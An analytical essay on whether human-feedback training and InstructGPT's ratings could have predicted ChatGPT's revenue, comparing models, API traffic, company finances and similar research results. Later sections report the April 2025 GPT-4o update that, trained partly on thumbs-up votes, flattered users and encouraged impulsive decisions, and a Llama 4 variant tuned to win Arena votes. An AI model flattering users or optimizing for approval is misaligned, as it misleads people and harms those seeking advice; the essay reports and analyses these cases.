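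Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about equal to what text-davinci-002 achieved with four examples. Adding examples made the new model worse. The 1.3B InstructGPT model had shown a similar pattern on film reviews. Newcomers again stood to gain far more than developers who already had a working prompt.

The new model, text-davinci-003, was better at writing than text-davinci-002. It could produce a rhyming poem on request and came closer to iambic pentameter, which text-davinci-002 ignored. In a sample of 100, Scale's workers also preferred text-davinci-003's explanations of its classifications about 75% of the time, even though only text-davinci-002 was given a solved example.

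Length complicates these judgements. On 60 Wikipedia introductions, the new model's outputs were about 65% longer than the older model's. Asked for a one-sentence summary, the new model used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model, and its shortest attempt was 32 words. Scale found that the extra text usually contained something important but that the summaries were wordy, and it recommended the older model to customers who value brevity. The 2020 labelers preferred longer summaries, which suggests a possible cause. At equal prices per token, a customer pays 65% more for output that is 65% longer, and also spends more time reading it.

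Both models in this comparison belong to the GPT-3.5 series, so it is cleaner than comparing text-davinci-003 with the original GPT-3, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the newer model may have learned from newer or better labels.

### Would supervised training on good dialogues have been enough?

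The dispute became public after ChatGPT's success. Paul Christiano had led the team behind the 2020 summarization paper and co-written the InstructGPT paper. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he wrote that "RLHF is just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time. In the comments, he said ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He called the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 modest, and thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

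Christiano helped develop the method and knew it as well as almost anyone, though he may have been inclined to exaggerate its importance. He also had a reason to play it down, because he was replying to critics who held that his research had sped up the commercial race in AI. He had left OpenAI at the start of 2021, well before it trained ChatGPT.

A commenter who disagreed with Christiano argued that demonstrations are a clumsy means of control, because it is hard to write enough good dialogues to cover every situation in which a chatbot might say something controversial. The commenter considered such remarks the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that demonstrations give finer control over what a model learns, although he agreed that supervised fine-tuning gives worse results. Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve good responses only a little while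 preventing many more bad ones. If so, average accuracy and win rates would understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst replies.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, seemed to provide a test. Users soon published long conversations in which it was hostile or bizarre. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had used an advanced OpenAI model without the RLHF that went into ChatGPT. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted the guess on his blog that month and called it speculation, though it matched some of his own suspicions. The commenter who had disagreed with Christiano then argued that, if the guess was right, Bing showed that a chatbot needed RLHF, rather than its nearest alternative, to be a viable product.

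The argument depends on whether Microsoft used RLHF for Bing at launch, which nobody outside the companies had confirmed. In March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, mentioned that a new setting switched between models with different fine-tuning and RLHF. Microsoft was therefore using RLHF by then, but it may not have been at launch.

Even if the guess was correct, Bing is a poor test of supervised training in general. The chatbot also searched the web and held long conversations, and Microsoft may have trained it badly. One reply in the discussion pointed out that Bing repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not, although OpenAI had also trained that model without reinforcement learning. text-davinci-002 is the better-documented case, and businesses had used it for months without a comparable scandal. However, it was a tool for developers and was not exposed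 to millions of curious people trying to provoke it.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect a difference between learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Goldberg (2023) came to think that demonstrations alone aren't sufficient for models like ChatGPT and that they require reinforcement learning. A demonstration shows one good answer, and training on it penalizes the model for giving a different answer that is just as good, whereas a reward can credit both. Demonstrations may also teach a model to make up facts, because a labeler's correct answer can contain information that was missing from the model's earlier training. Under reinforcement learning, a wrong answer loses reward, so the model can learn to answer "I don't know" instead.

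InstructGPT's results don't support the worry about bluffing, since the supervised model made up facts less often than the models trained with RLHF. But that test covered tasks whose answers were in the prompt, and the worry applies when a model has to rely on its own knowledge.

Later experiments have narrowed the disagreement. Some methods replace PPO with ordinary supervised training on outputs selected by a reward model, and at least one has achieved higher reward than PPO. The choice is then more about how to use human comparisons than about whether to use demonstrations or reinforcement learning. In 2024 experiments at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, reinforcement learning added two to three points to a 9B supervised model's average test score, which fits Christiano's "nearly as well".

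ByteDance found in 2025 that RLHF was about as good as choosing the best of five supervised answers, which implies a clear preference for RLHF over a single supervised answer. If six independent answers from the supervised model are split into a group of five and one on its own, the best of the six has a 5/6 chance of being in the group of five. By the reward model's scoring, the best of five therefore beats a single supervised answer 83% of the time, though people would agree with the reward model less often than that.

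A company could get this improvement without reinforcement learning by generating five answers to every request and showing the customer one. At the API's volume in March 2021, with a 175B model, the four extra answers would take about 97 petaflop/s-days of compute every day, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 60 in total. These figures come from different companies and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reinforcement learning could have saved more compute within a day than it used, even if supervised training and a reward model could match its answers.

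## Following the evidence from customers to revenue

Every measure of InstructGPT's quality discussed so far came from labelers or automatic tests, not from paying customers. A labeler has to pick one of two outputs even if both are useless, and earns the same whichever one wins. A customer who builds a model into a product pays a bill every month, hears complaints when the outputs are bad, and can stop paying. Traffic figures also count a prompt every time a product sends it, whereas OpenAI had removed most such repetition from its test prompts.

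Customers' choices rarely give a clean comparison of the text, because they also depend on habit, defaults, price and speed. Compared with a win rate, a change in what customers use is therefore better evidence that a company will sell more of a product, but worse evidence of why.

### Half of the API's traffic

OpenAI put its first instruction-following models on the API in January 2021 and kept them in beta for a year, alongside the original GPT-3. When InstructGPT became the default in January 2022, VentureBeat reported that about half of the API's traffic had already been going through it. That figure roughly quantified Jan Leike's claim that customers preferred it to GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and said that from "a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better.

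The figure is valuable because it dates from before InstructGPT became the default, when customers still had to choose it. Kahn noted on the day of the launch that customers could still opt for GPT-3 after the switch.

Outsiders could read about the models by November 2021, but the traffic share and the remarks by Leike and Sutskever became public only with the launch. A forecaster limited to information available by 26 January 2022 therefore had no figure for how customers had responded.

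How impressive is half? It depends on how many customers could use the models, because

InstructGPT's share of traffic = share of traffic from customers with access × share of their traffic that they sent to InstructGPT

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had piloted InstructGPT with "select customers", but the public figures don't show how much of the API's traffic those customers produced. If they produced 60% of it, they had moved 83% of their traffic to the new models, which is close to a complete conversion. If every customer had access, customers had left half of their traffic on the older models after a year, which is a much more mixed result.

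The customers in the pilot may also not have been typical. OpenAI may have invited those who seemed likely to benefit, or the volunteers may have been the ones struggling with GPT-3. Either would make the preference look stronger than it was among customers in general. On the other hand, the share may understate the preference among developers who were starting something new, because a company with a finished product and prompts tuned for GPT-3 had a reason not to switch even if it thought the new model was better.

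InstructGPT's share of API traffic doesn't show whether it brought in new revenue. Suppose the API handles 100 units of traffic when the beta begins. If customers move 50 of those units to InstructGPT, the total stays at 100. If existing traffic stays on the older models and new customers bring another 100 units to InstructGPT, the total rises to 200. InstructGPT has half of the traffic in both cases, but at equal prices revenue is flat in the first and doubles in the second. Sutskever's remark has the same limitation because it compares OpenAI's models with each other without indicating the size of the market they shared.

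Traffic is also an imperfect proxy for revenue. OpenAI sold the models in several sizes at different prices, and neither Leike nor VentureBeat specified whether "half" meant half of requests or half of words. A single large application could account for much of that traffic. The share also isn't evidence about reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not used for these models.

Despite these doubts, the figure was a better reason to expect customers to switch than any win rate in the InstructGPT paper. By the time the paper came out, much of the predicted switching had already happened, but outsiders had very little evidence about revenue.

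### How small the market was

In January 2022 the API was OpenAI's only commercial product, so its sales would be the natural measure of what customers thought the models were worth. OpenAI's revenue for 2021 does not seem to be public. For 2022, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) cites documents seen by Fortune that projected just under $30 million, and Business 2 Community relayed a figure of $28 million from The Information, a technology news site.

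The same documents listed costs of $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other operations. Kahn gives the total, $544.5 million, as the projected net loss. Futurism describes it as the year's expenses, which fits the breakdown. If so, the loss after revenue was nearer $515 million.

InstructGPT was the default on OpenAI's API for about eleven months of 2022. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue that year came from instruction-following models, which is unlikely because it still sold others, sales of models trained with human feedback were below $30 million. That was little money for such a heavily used API, which was already producing 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021. If the volume in 2022 was no lower, OpenAI earned at most about $18 per million words.

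During 2022, labelers preferred the new models and customers had adopted them, but revenue was still tiny compared with what followed. Outsiders couldn't have seen this at the time, because Fortune didn't publish the revenue figure until 25 January 2023. At the end of 2022, according to Futurism, Reuters reported OpenAI's projections for the next two years, but ChatGPT was already out by then.

### Products built on models without human feedback

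Before then, an outsider who wanted to know what language models were worth had to look at the companies that built products on them. The two best-known examples are Jasper, which sold a writing tool for marketers, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

Jasper's founders turned to GPT-3 after an earlier product stalled and they laid off half their staff. According to Contrary Research, an investment research publisher, they began exploring the model in October 2020 and launched in January 2021 with templates that helped customers write Facebook and Google ads. The company's annual recurring revenue reached $42.5 million for 2021.

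Annual recurring revenue is usually the latest month's subscriptions multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company collects much less than that figure during the year. Sacra's *Jasper*, another investor's profile, puts Jasper's growth at 30% a month. If its recurring revenue stood at $42.5 million in December 2021 and had grown at that rate all year, customers had paid the company about $15 million in total.

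For 2022, Sacra expected Jasper's recurring revenue to pass $75 million, while Jasper (2022) announced that it had more than doubled, which would put it above $85 million. If revenue grew steadily towards either figure, Jasper would have collected roughly $60 million during the year. That is about twice what OpenAI, whose models Jasper was using, collected from all its customers.

Jasper must have developed its first version mostly on base models, because it was working with GPT-3 before OpenAI offered an instruction-following model. It may well have moved some templates to InstructGPT later, though which versions it used is unclear. Its early sales are therefore good evidence that a base model could support a business, but its growth in 2022 is much weaker evidence.

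Copilot is a clearer case. It ran on Codex, which, according to Kahn, OpenAI made by fine-tuning a GPT model on computer code. This didn't require labelers to compare answers. Microsoft's GitHub released Copilot to the public in June 2022 after a year of limited preview. On 26 July, Microsoft announced that Copilot had added 400,000 subscribers, CIO Dive reported. If all of them paid the $10 monthly price, that came to $48 million a year. The total was probably lower, since students and maintainers of open-source projects got Copilot for free. By January 2023, more than a million people had used it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft attracting users to its code-writing, generative AI software* (2023).

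Both products avoided the weakness that human-feedback training corrects. A programmer who has typed half a function wants the rest of it, so a model that continues text is what they need. Jasper's templates made text continuation useful for marketing too. The customer filled in a few details about a product, and Jasper turned them into a prompt for GPT-3 to continue, so customers didn't have to learn to write prompts themselves.

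These sales show that demand for language models was growing fast in 2021 and 2022 for reasons other than human feedback, so a forecaster should compare OpenAI's later revenue with what base models would have earned, not with zero. They also show the limits of Jasper's templates. Somebody at Jasper had to design each one, and customers whose needs no template covered were back to struggling with GPT-3. A model that follows plain instructions lets customers invent their own uses without OpenAI having to foresee them.

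Investors had noticed the demand before ChatGPT existed. The Decoder reported in *AI content platform Jasper.ai raises $125 million* that Jasper had raised the money in October 2022 at a $1.5 billion valuation. An outsider could fairly have treated this as evidence that businesses would pay for generated text, but it was almost no evidence for the value of human feedback, because Jasper had started without it.

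### From a preferred output to a payment

The gap between InstructGPT's popularity and its revenue is easier to understand if revenue from subscriptions is written as a product of three numbers:

revenue = people reached × share who pay × yearly price

Output quality affects revenue only by changing these three factors. Better outputs may persuade more people to pay, lead users to tell their friends, or allow a higher price if competitors can't match them. A win rate measures none of these effects, and whether they happen depends on what was holding customers back.

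Suppose, with invented figures, that human-feedback training raises a model's share of usable replies from 60% to 90%. The possible buyers are 10,000 developers and 5 million members of the public. The developers have working prompts and check the output before using it, so 60% is enough for any of them who have a use for the model. A few hobbyists among the public are also content with 60%, but most members of the public who might pay would do so only if at least 85% of replies were usable.

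| Possible buyers | Usable replies | People who pay | Yearly price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 developers | 60% | 4,000 | $1,000 | $4 million |
| 10,000 developers | 90% | 4,000 | $1,000 | $4 million |
| 5 million members of the public | 60% | 50,000 | $100 | $5 million |
| 5 million members of the public | 80% | 50,000 | $100 | $5 million |
| 5 million members of the public | 90% | 500,000 | $100 | $50 million |

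Labelers would prefer the better model by the same margin whether the customers were developers or the public. Revenue from developers stays the same, because it was limited by how many of them had a use for the model. Revenue from the public rises tenfold, but only when quality passes 85%. The first two-thirds of the improvement, from 60% to 80%, adds no revenue, so a company that stopped at 80% might conclude that quality didn't matter.

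The API's customers in 2022 look more like the first group than the second. They were mainly developers, many of whom could already get something useful out of GPT-3. They could prefer InstructGPT and move their traffic to it without spending more. The improvement was largest for people who would simply type a request and expect an answer, but most of them had no reason to sign up for a developer service.

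Businesses have combined the three numbers in very different ways. At the end of 2022, Jasper had close to 100,000 paying customers, each worth around $850 a year if its recurring revenue was $85 million. By contrast, TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives ChatGPT more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million, or roughly one in eighteen, pay. At that scale, even a small increase in the share who pay is worth a great deal. But an improvement that only makes non-paying users happier adds to the cost of serving them without bringing in subscriptions.

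### ChatGPT's growth, and how far it surprised OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. MIT Technology Review (2023) cited estimates of 100 million users in January, two months after the launch.

OpenAI's staff had expected ChatGPT to attract far less interest. According to an account quoted on Willison's blog, employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it received. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

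OpenAI had nearly given up on the chatbot. A team started building it in early 2022, partly because conversation would provide a steady supply of human feedback, and let outside testers try it. Brockman told Kahn that the testers didn't take to it as OpenAI had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then turned to expert chatbots for particular professions, but had trouble with those too, partly because it lacked suitable data. It decided to release the general chatbot only after that.

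Other people at OpenAI remember the testing more favourably. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said the private beta had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the reinforcement learning team, told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tested it and basically liked it, but "no one really raved about it". He added that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, because the company had already finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model.

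In 2022, these people knew the labelers' ratings, the API's revenue and almost two years of its traffic, and they had used the product itself. They were still wrong by a factor of ten or more about the number of users. Their mistake is a strong reason to doubt that an outsider could have predicted ChatGPT's popularity from the InstructGPT paper, which contained less information on all of these points.

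The testers' response also fits the chain from quality to revenue. Thirty or forty people can report whether they like a product, but a group that small can hardly show what happens when millions of strangers swap ideas for using it. Schulman thought this exchange of ideas was part of the explanation. Users showed each other what worked, which gave newcomers an answer to the question that had puzzled the first testers.

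### Four changes at once

ChatGPT differed from the original InstructGPT in its underlying model, its training on dialogue, its interface and its price. The models that OpenAI sold on the API during 2022 help to separate some of these changes:

| | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | GPT-3.5 series | GPT-3.5 series | GPT-3.5 series |
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes |
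| Extra dialogue data | No | No | Yes |
| Made for | Developers | Developers | Anyone |
| Price at launch | Paid | Paid | Free |

A stronger model alone was not enough to attract the public. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and Schulman said the models' raw abilities didn't differ substantially on standard benchmarks. Paul Christiano's explanation for the failure of earlier chatbots implies that the stronger model may still have been necessary. Fedus said there had been so many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that he knew the odds were against ChatGPT.

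The table is less helpful on RLHF. The RLHF model text-davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT, so nobody can know whether it would have found a wide audience on its own. It was also a model for developers, and most people would probably never have heard of it.

Labelers also gave feedback on dialogue. They compared replies within conversations and rewarded some behaviour that a single request would seldom call for, such as asking a follow-up question when the user's meaning was unclear. Fedus told Heaven that the team had added only some conversational data and adjusted the training a little, and hadn't wanted to present the result as a big advance, but that the data ended up having a large positive effect. Schulman said users could get what they wanted by going back and forth. That benefit requires both a model that can handle corrections and an interface that keeps the conversation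 going, so it is hard to credit to either one.

Altman gave the same two causes together. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that usability mattered, "both the RLHF and the interface to it", rather than the underlying model. Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. He also suggested that it made things up a little less, which may have put it "slightly above threshold". If he is right, a modest gain in quality had a large effect because it came at the point where many people changed their minds, like the step past 85% in the invented example.

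All of these explanations come from people at OpenAI speaking after ChatGPT's success, and Schulman and Leike had spent years on the training methods they credited. When asked why ChatGPT had suddenly become popular, Leike, the most candid of them, said the team didn't understand it and would love to.

None of them emphasized price much, although it probably mattered a lot. ChatGPT was free to anyone who signed up, and OpenAI paid for the computing. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that it cost $700,000 a day to run, according to Futurism. At that rate, six weeks of ChatGPT cost as much as OpenAI had earned in all of 2022. Few companies could have afforded this. OpenAI could because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and was about to invest up to $10 billion more. A forecaster could not have learned from the InstructGPT experiment that an investor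 would be willing to pay for this.

No single percentage of ChatGPT's success can be credited to human feedback, because the factors behind its revenue multiply. Suppose that human feedback makes users ten times as likely to pay, and that a free chat interface reaches a hundred times as many people. Together they multiply revenue by 1,000. Without human feedback the company would lose 90% of that revenue, and without the interface 99%, so each appears to be responsible for nearly all of it. A forecaster in early 2022 had evidence only about the effect of human feedback.

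### Revenue after ChatGPT

The documents that gave OpenAI's revenue for 2022 also contained its forecasts for the next two years, which turned out to be much too low.

| Year | OpenAI's projection | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Just under $30 million | $28 million |
| 2023 | $200 million | $80 million a month by August |
| 2024 | Over $1 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | | $13.07 billion |

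The August 2023 figure comes from *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023), which relayed a report by The Information. TechSpot took the 2024 and 2025 figures from leaked audited accounts. By these figures, revenue grew more than a hundredfold in two years and more than four hundredfold in three, but OpenAI's losses also grew, to $21 billion in 2025.

The growth in revenue came only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 developing ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reported in May that, since the launch, the company was on track for hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

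Fortune (2024), citing documents seen by the New York Times, breaks down OpenAI's expected 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion into $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from its other business. The $1 billion is more useful for separating the causes, because it is over thirty times OpenAI's entire 2022 revenue and presumably came largely from companies that used the models in their own products. Those companies paid for the models rather than for a chat interface. But ChatGPT's fame may have brought many of them to OpenAI, and by then they could also buy GPT-4 and its successors, which were far more capable than anything on the API in 2022.

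## Comparing with similar results and what became of them

*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) came out in September 2020, the same month as OpenAI's summarization paper. It reported a model that outscored GPT-3 on a set of language tests despite being 785 times smaller, while OpenAI's human-feedback model had beaten a rival only ten times its size. A forecaster who ranked experiments by size ratio would have expected more from Schick and Schütze's result, but it led to nothing like ChatGPT.

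One success is therefore weak evidence that a signal is reliable. A forecaster needs the hit rate:

hit rate = promising results that led to a successful product / all promising results of that kind

Suppose 50 papers report a small model matching a large one, and two of them lead to successful products, a hit rate of 4%. Anyone who starts from the two products and looks back for early signs will find such a paper both times, and may conclude that such results always predict success.

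The ten cases below form two groups. The first contains well-known results from 2020 to 2022 in which a language model matched a larger one. It omits forgotten results, most of which presumably produced nothing of commercial value, so it makes the success rate look too high. The second contains systems that raters or users preferred, or that companies trained on human ratings, but that did not become a product like ChatGPT. They were chosen because they disappointed, so they show how a good rating can fail to predict commercial success, but not how often it does.

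### Small models that matched larger ones

Schick and Schütze's method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), turns a task into filling a gap in a sentence. To classify a restaurant review, it adds "It was" and a gap, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "great" and "terrible". The researchers fine-tuned several models on 32 labeled examples per task, using different wordings of the gap sentence. They used those models to label up to 20,000 more examples, then trained a final classifier on these labels.

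On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, PET averaged 74.0 and an iterated version 75.4, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3. But the small model was trained on the 32 examples, whereas GPT-3 saw them only in its prompt, so, as with InstructGPT, only one side had extra training. The 785-fold ratio in parameter count also exaggerates the difference in computing. The small model, ALBERT, reuses the same parameters in all twelve of its layers, so it does roughly as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 2.4 billion parameters. GPT-3 did about 70 times as much.

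A business with plenty of labeled data had no reason to choose either model, because an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the full datasets scored 89.3. A business with little data could use PET, but the resulting classifier handled only one task and could only choose among answers specified in advance. Somebody also had to write the gap sentences and run the training, which took only a few hours on one graphics processor, while a GPT-3 customer could just type a request.

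A year later, two groups tried to make models follow instructions on tasks they had never trained on. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an 11B model, T0, on many public datasets rewritten as instructions. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 test datasets. At Google, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did much the same with a model called FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples.

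FLAN had 137 billion parameters, so it was not much smaller than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues found that the same training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. Fine-tuning on instructions became a standard step in building chatbots. However, OpenAI had been selling models trained on demonstrations since January 2021, before either paper appeared, so the practice would probably have spread without the papers. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 models tuned on both groups' datasets.

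The other two cases come from DeepMind. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model that looks up passages similar to the text it is processing and uses them to predict what comes next. With 7.5 billion parameters and a database of 2 trillion tokens, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3. Many commercial chatbots now look things up too, but usually by adding documents to the prompt, which works with an existing model and doesn't require RETRO's special architecture.

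*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that companies had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. It compared Chinchilla, a 70B model, with Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280B model. Training Chinchilla took about as much computing as training Gopher but used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions, against 60% for Gopher, and needed about a quarter as much computing per token to run.

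| Model | Size | Larger rival | Size ratio | Measure | Did the method enter products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 223 million | GPT-3 | 785 | Tests with set answers | No major product known |
| RETRO | 7.5 billion | GPT-3 | 23 | Predicting text | Retrieval did, mostly in another form |
| T0 | 11 billion | GPT-3 | 16 | Tests with set answers | Instruction tuning did |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Gopher | 4 | Mostly exams and other tests | Yes, as a guide to training |
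| FLAN | 137 billion | GPT-3 | 1.3 | Mostly tests with set answers | Instruction tuning did |

PET has the largest ratio and the least commercial influence, while Chinchilla has one of the smallest ratios and probably the most influence. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason for one. A huge ratio usually means that the large model was at a disadvantage, or that the test covered something a small model can learn quickly. DeepMind gave Chinchilla and Gopher the same computing budget, so any company training a large model could expect to repeat Chinchilla's gain.

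### What set InstructGPT apart

InstructGPT was tested differently from all five. Its prompts came from users of a commercial service, many of the prompts had no single right answer, and human judges compared the outputs. The other researchers relied mainly on automatic scores. OpenAI could also put the result straight into a product it already sold, whereas T0 came from an open research collaboration with no paying users.

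Low cost is a weaker explanation, because PET was far cheaper than human-feedback training. But PET required new examples and another round of training for each new task, whereas OpenAI paid for training once to cover all its customers' tasks.

Such differences are easy to find once the winner is known. InstructGPT differs from PET in dozens of ways, including the fame of its developer, and five cases are too few to show which ones mattered. Chinchilla is a counterexample, because it had neither customers' prompts nor cheap training, yet companies widely adopted its lesson. It offered them a way to spend less on models they were going to build anyway. Customers' prompts and human judges seem much more useful for predicting whether people will like a product than whether engineers will adopt a method.

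### Chatbots that raters liked in 2021 and 2022

Google announced LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter chatbot, in May 2021. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes its training. Crowdworkers rated replies for qualities such as good sense, specificity, interest and safety, and the model learned to predict those ratings. For each response, LaMDA wrote several replies, discarded any it predicted to be unsafe and gave the one with the highest predicted quality. This method used human feedback without reinforcement learning, and it improved the ratings.

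By January 2022 Google had a large dialogue model, LaMDA, with human ratings of its conversation, and a method for following instructions, FLAN, but no public chatbot. CNBC's *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology* (2022) reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff the company had to be more careful than a small startup because wrong answers could damage its reputation. When Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, it used a smaller version of LaMDA, which it replaced within about two months. LaMDA's raters had judged its conversation, but Google's decision depended on how much a bad answer would harm a company that people trusted for search results, so a startup with the same ratings could reasonably make the opposite choice.

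Sparrow's training most closely resembles ChatGPT's. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind started from Chinchilla and applied RLHF, using both people's preferences between replies and their judgements of whether a reply broke one of 23 rules. Sparrow could also search the web. Raters found its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind published these results in September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT's release, but kept Sparrow as a research model rather than releasing it.

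A forecaster could not have predicted from Sparrow's ratings alone that OpenAI's chatbot would become a mass product while DeepMind's stayed in the laboratory. The forecaster would also have needed to know about the companies, including that OpenAI had been selling access to its models for over two years and was willing to release a chatbot that made mistakes.

Meta released BlenderBot 3 (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) to the American public for free in August 2022. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet, and human judges rated it 31% higher overall than its predecessor. Users soon circulated its false and offensive remarks, some about Meta's chief executive, and it never attracted a large audience.

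BlenderBot 3 helps separate the causes of ChatGPT's success because it also had a conversational interface and was free, which evidently wasn't enough. Meta started from a base model comparable to the GPT-3 of 2020 and built BlenderBot 3 mainly for friendly, informed conversation rather than for drafting letters or fixing code. Its 31% improvement with raters was also relative to an earlier chatbot that few people used, and a model can improve that much without being good enough for people to keep using it.

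### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

All the ratings discussed so far came from paid raters. In April 2025, OpenAI had evidence from its own users and still drew the wrong conclusion from it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The automatic tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By that Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring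 the previous version on Monday.

Part of the cause was that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable replies. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the mistake because it relied partly on the same kind of vote that the model had been trained to attract. InstructGPT's researchers had at least brought in new labelers to guard against a similar problem.

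OpenAI withdrew the update because it might harm people, including those who use ChatGPT for personal advice. It gave no evidence that users were leaving, so the episode doesn't show that flattery loses customers. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable model, it brought back GPT-4o because many people still preferred its style. User preference affects what a company sells, but so does the risk of harm, which a preference test may not detect.

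### The Llama 4 version that won votes

By 2025 the best-known measure of preference was a public website, Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site turns the votes into scores with the same preference formula that reward models use, on a different scale. A lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of

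1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

so a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, leaving ties aside.

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version, which developers could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 comparisons involving this version, in which the model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers than its rivals and used many emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

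heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, in spite of its title, that the site had not expressly forbidden customized models and that Meta had labeled this one experimental. Meta replied that it was experimenting with different versions. When the site tested the version that people could actually download, older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it, AiNews reported. A forecaster who predicted Maverick's popularity from the 1417 would have been using the score of a different product.

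In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the problem went beyond one model. They examined data on two million Arena comparisons and identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Some large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. The researchers submitted models of their own to measure the effect of this. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledged this.

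Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The 17-point gap was due to chance, and even a real gap of that size would imply a win rate of only 52%. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, which is enough to move up several places but corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. Choosing among versions that really differ can add more. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, though chance may explain part of that gap too.

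Training on Arena conversations had a much bigger effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from similar prompts. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. OpenAI's training prompts in 2022 came from its customers, whereas Arena visitors pay nothing and may want something quite different from what a company's buyers want.

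### Whether preferred models get used more

If high ratings reliably led to high use, a forecaster could tolerate some gaming of the ratings. Researchers have begun to compare ratings with use, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Developers can switch models there fairly easily and every model's traffic is public, so ratings should have a good chance of predicting use.

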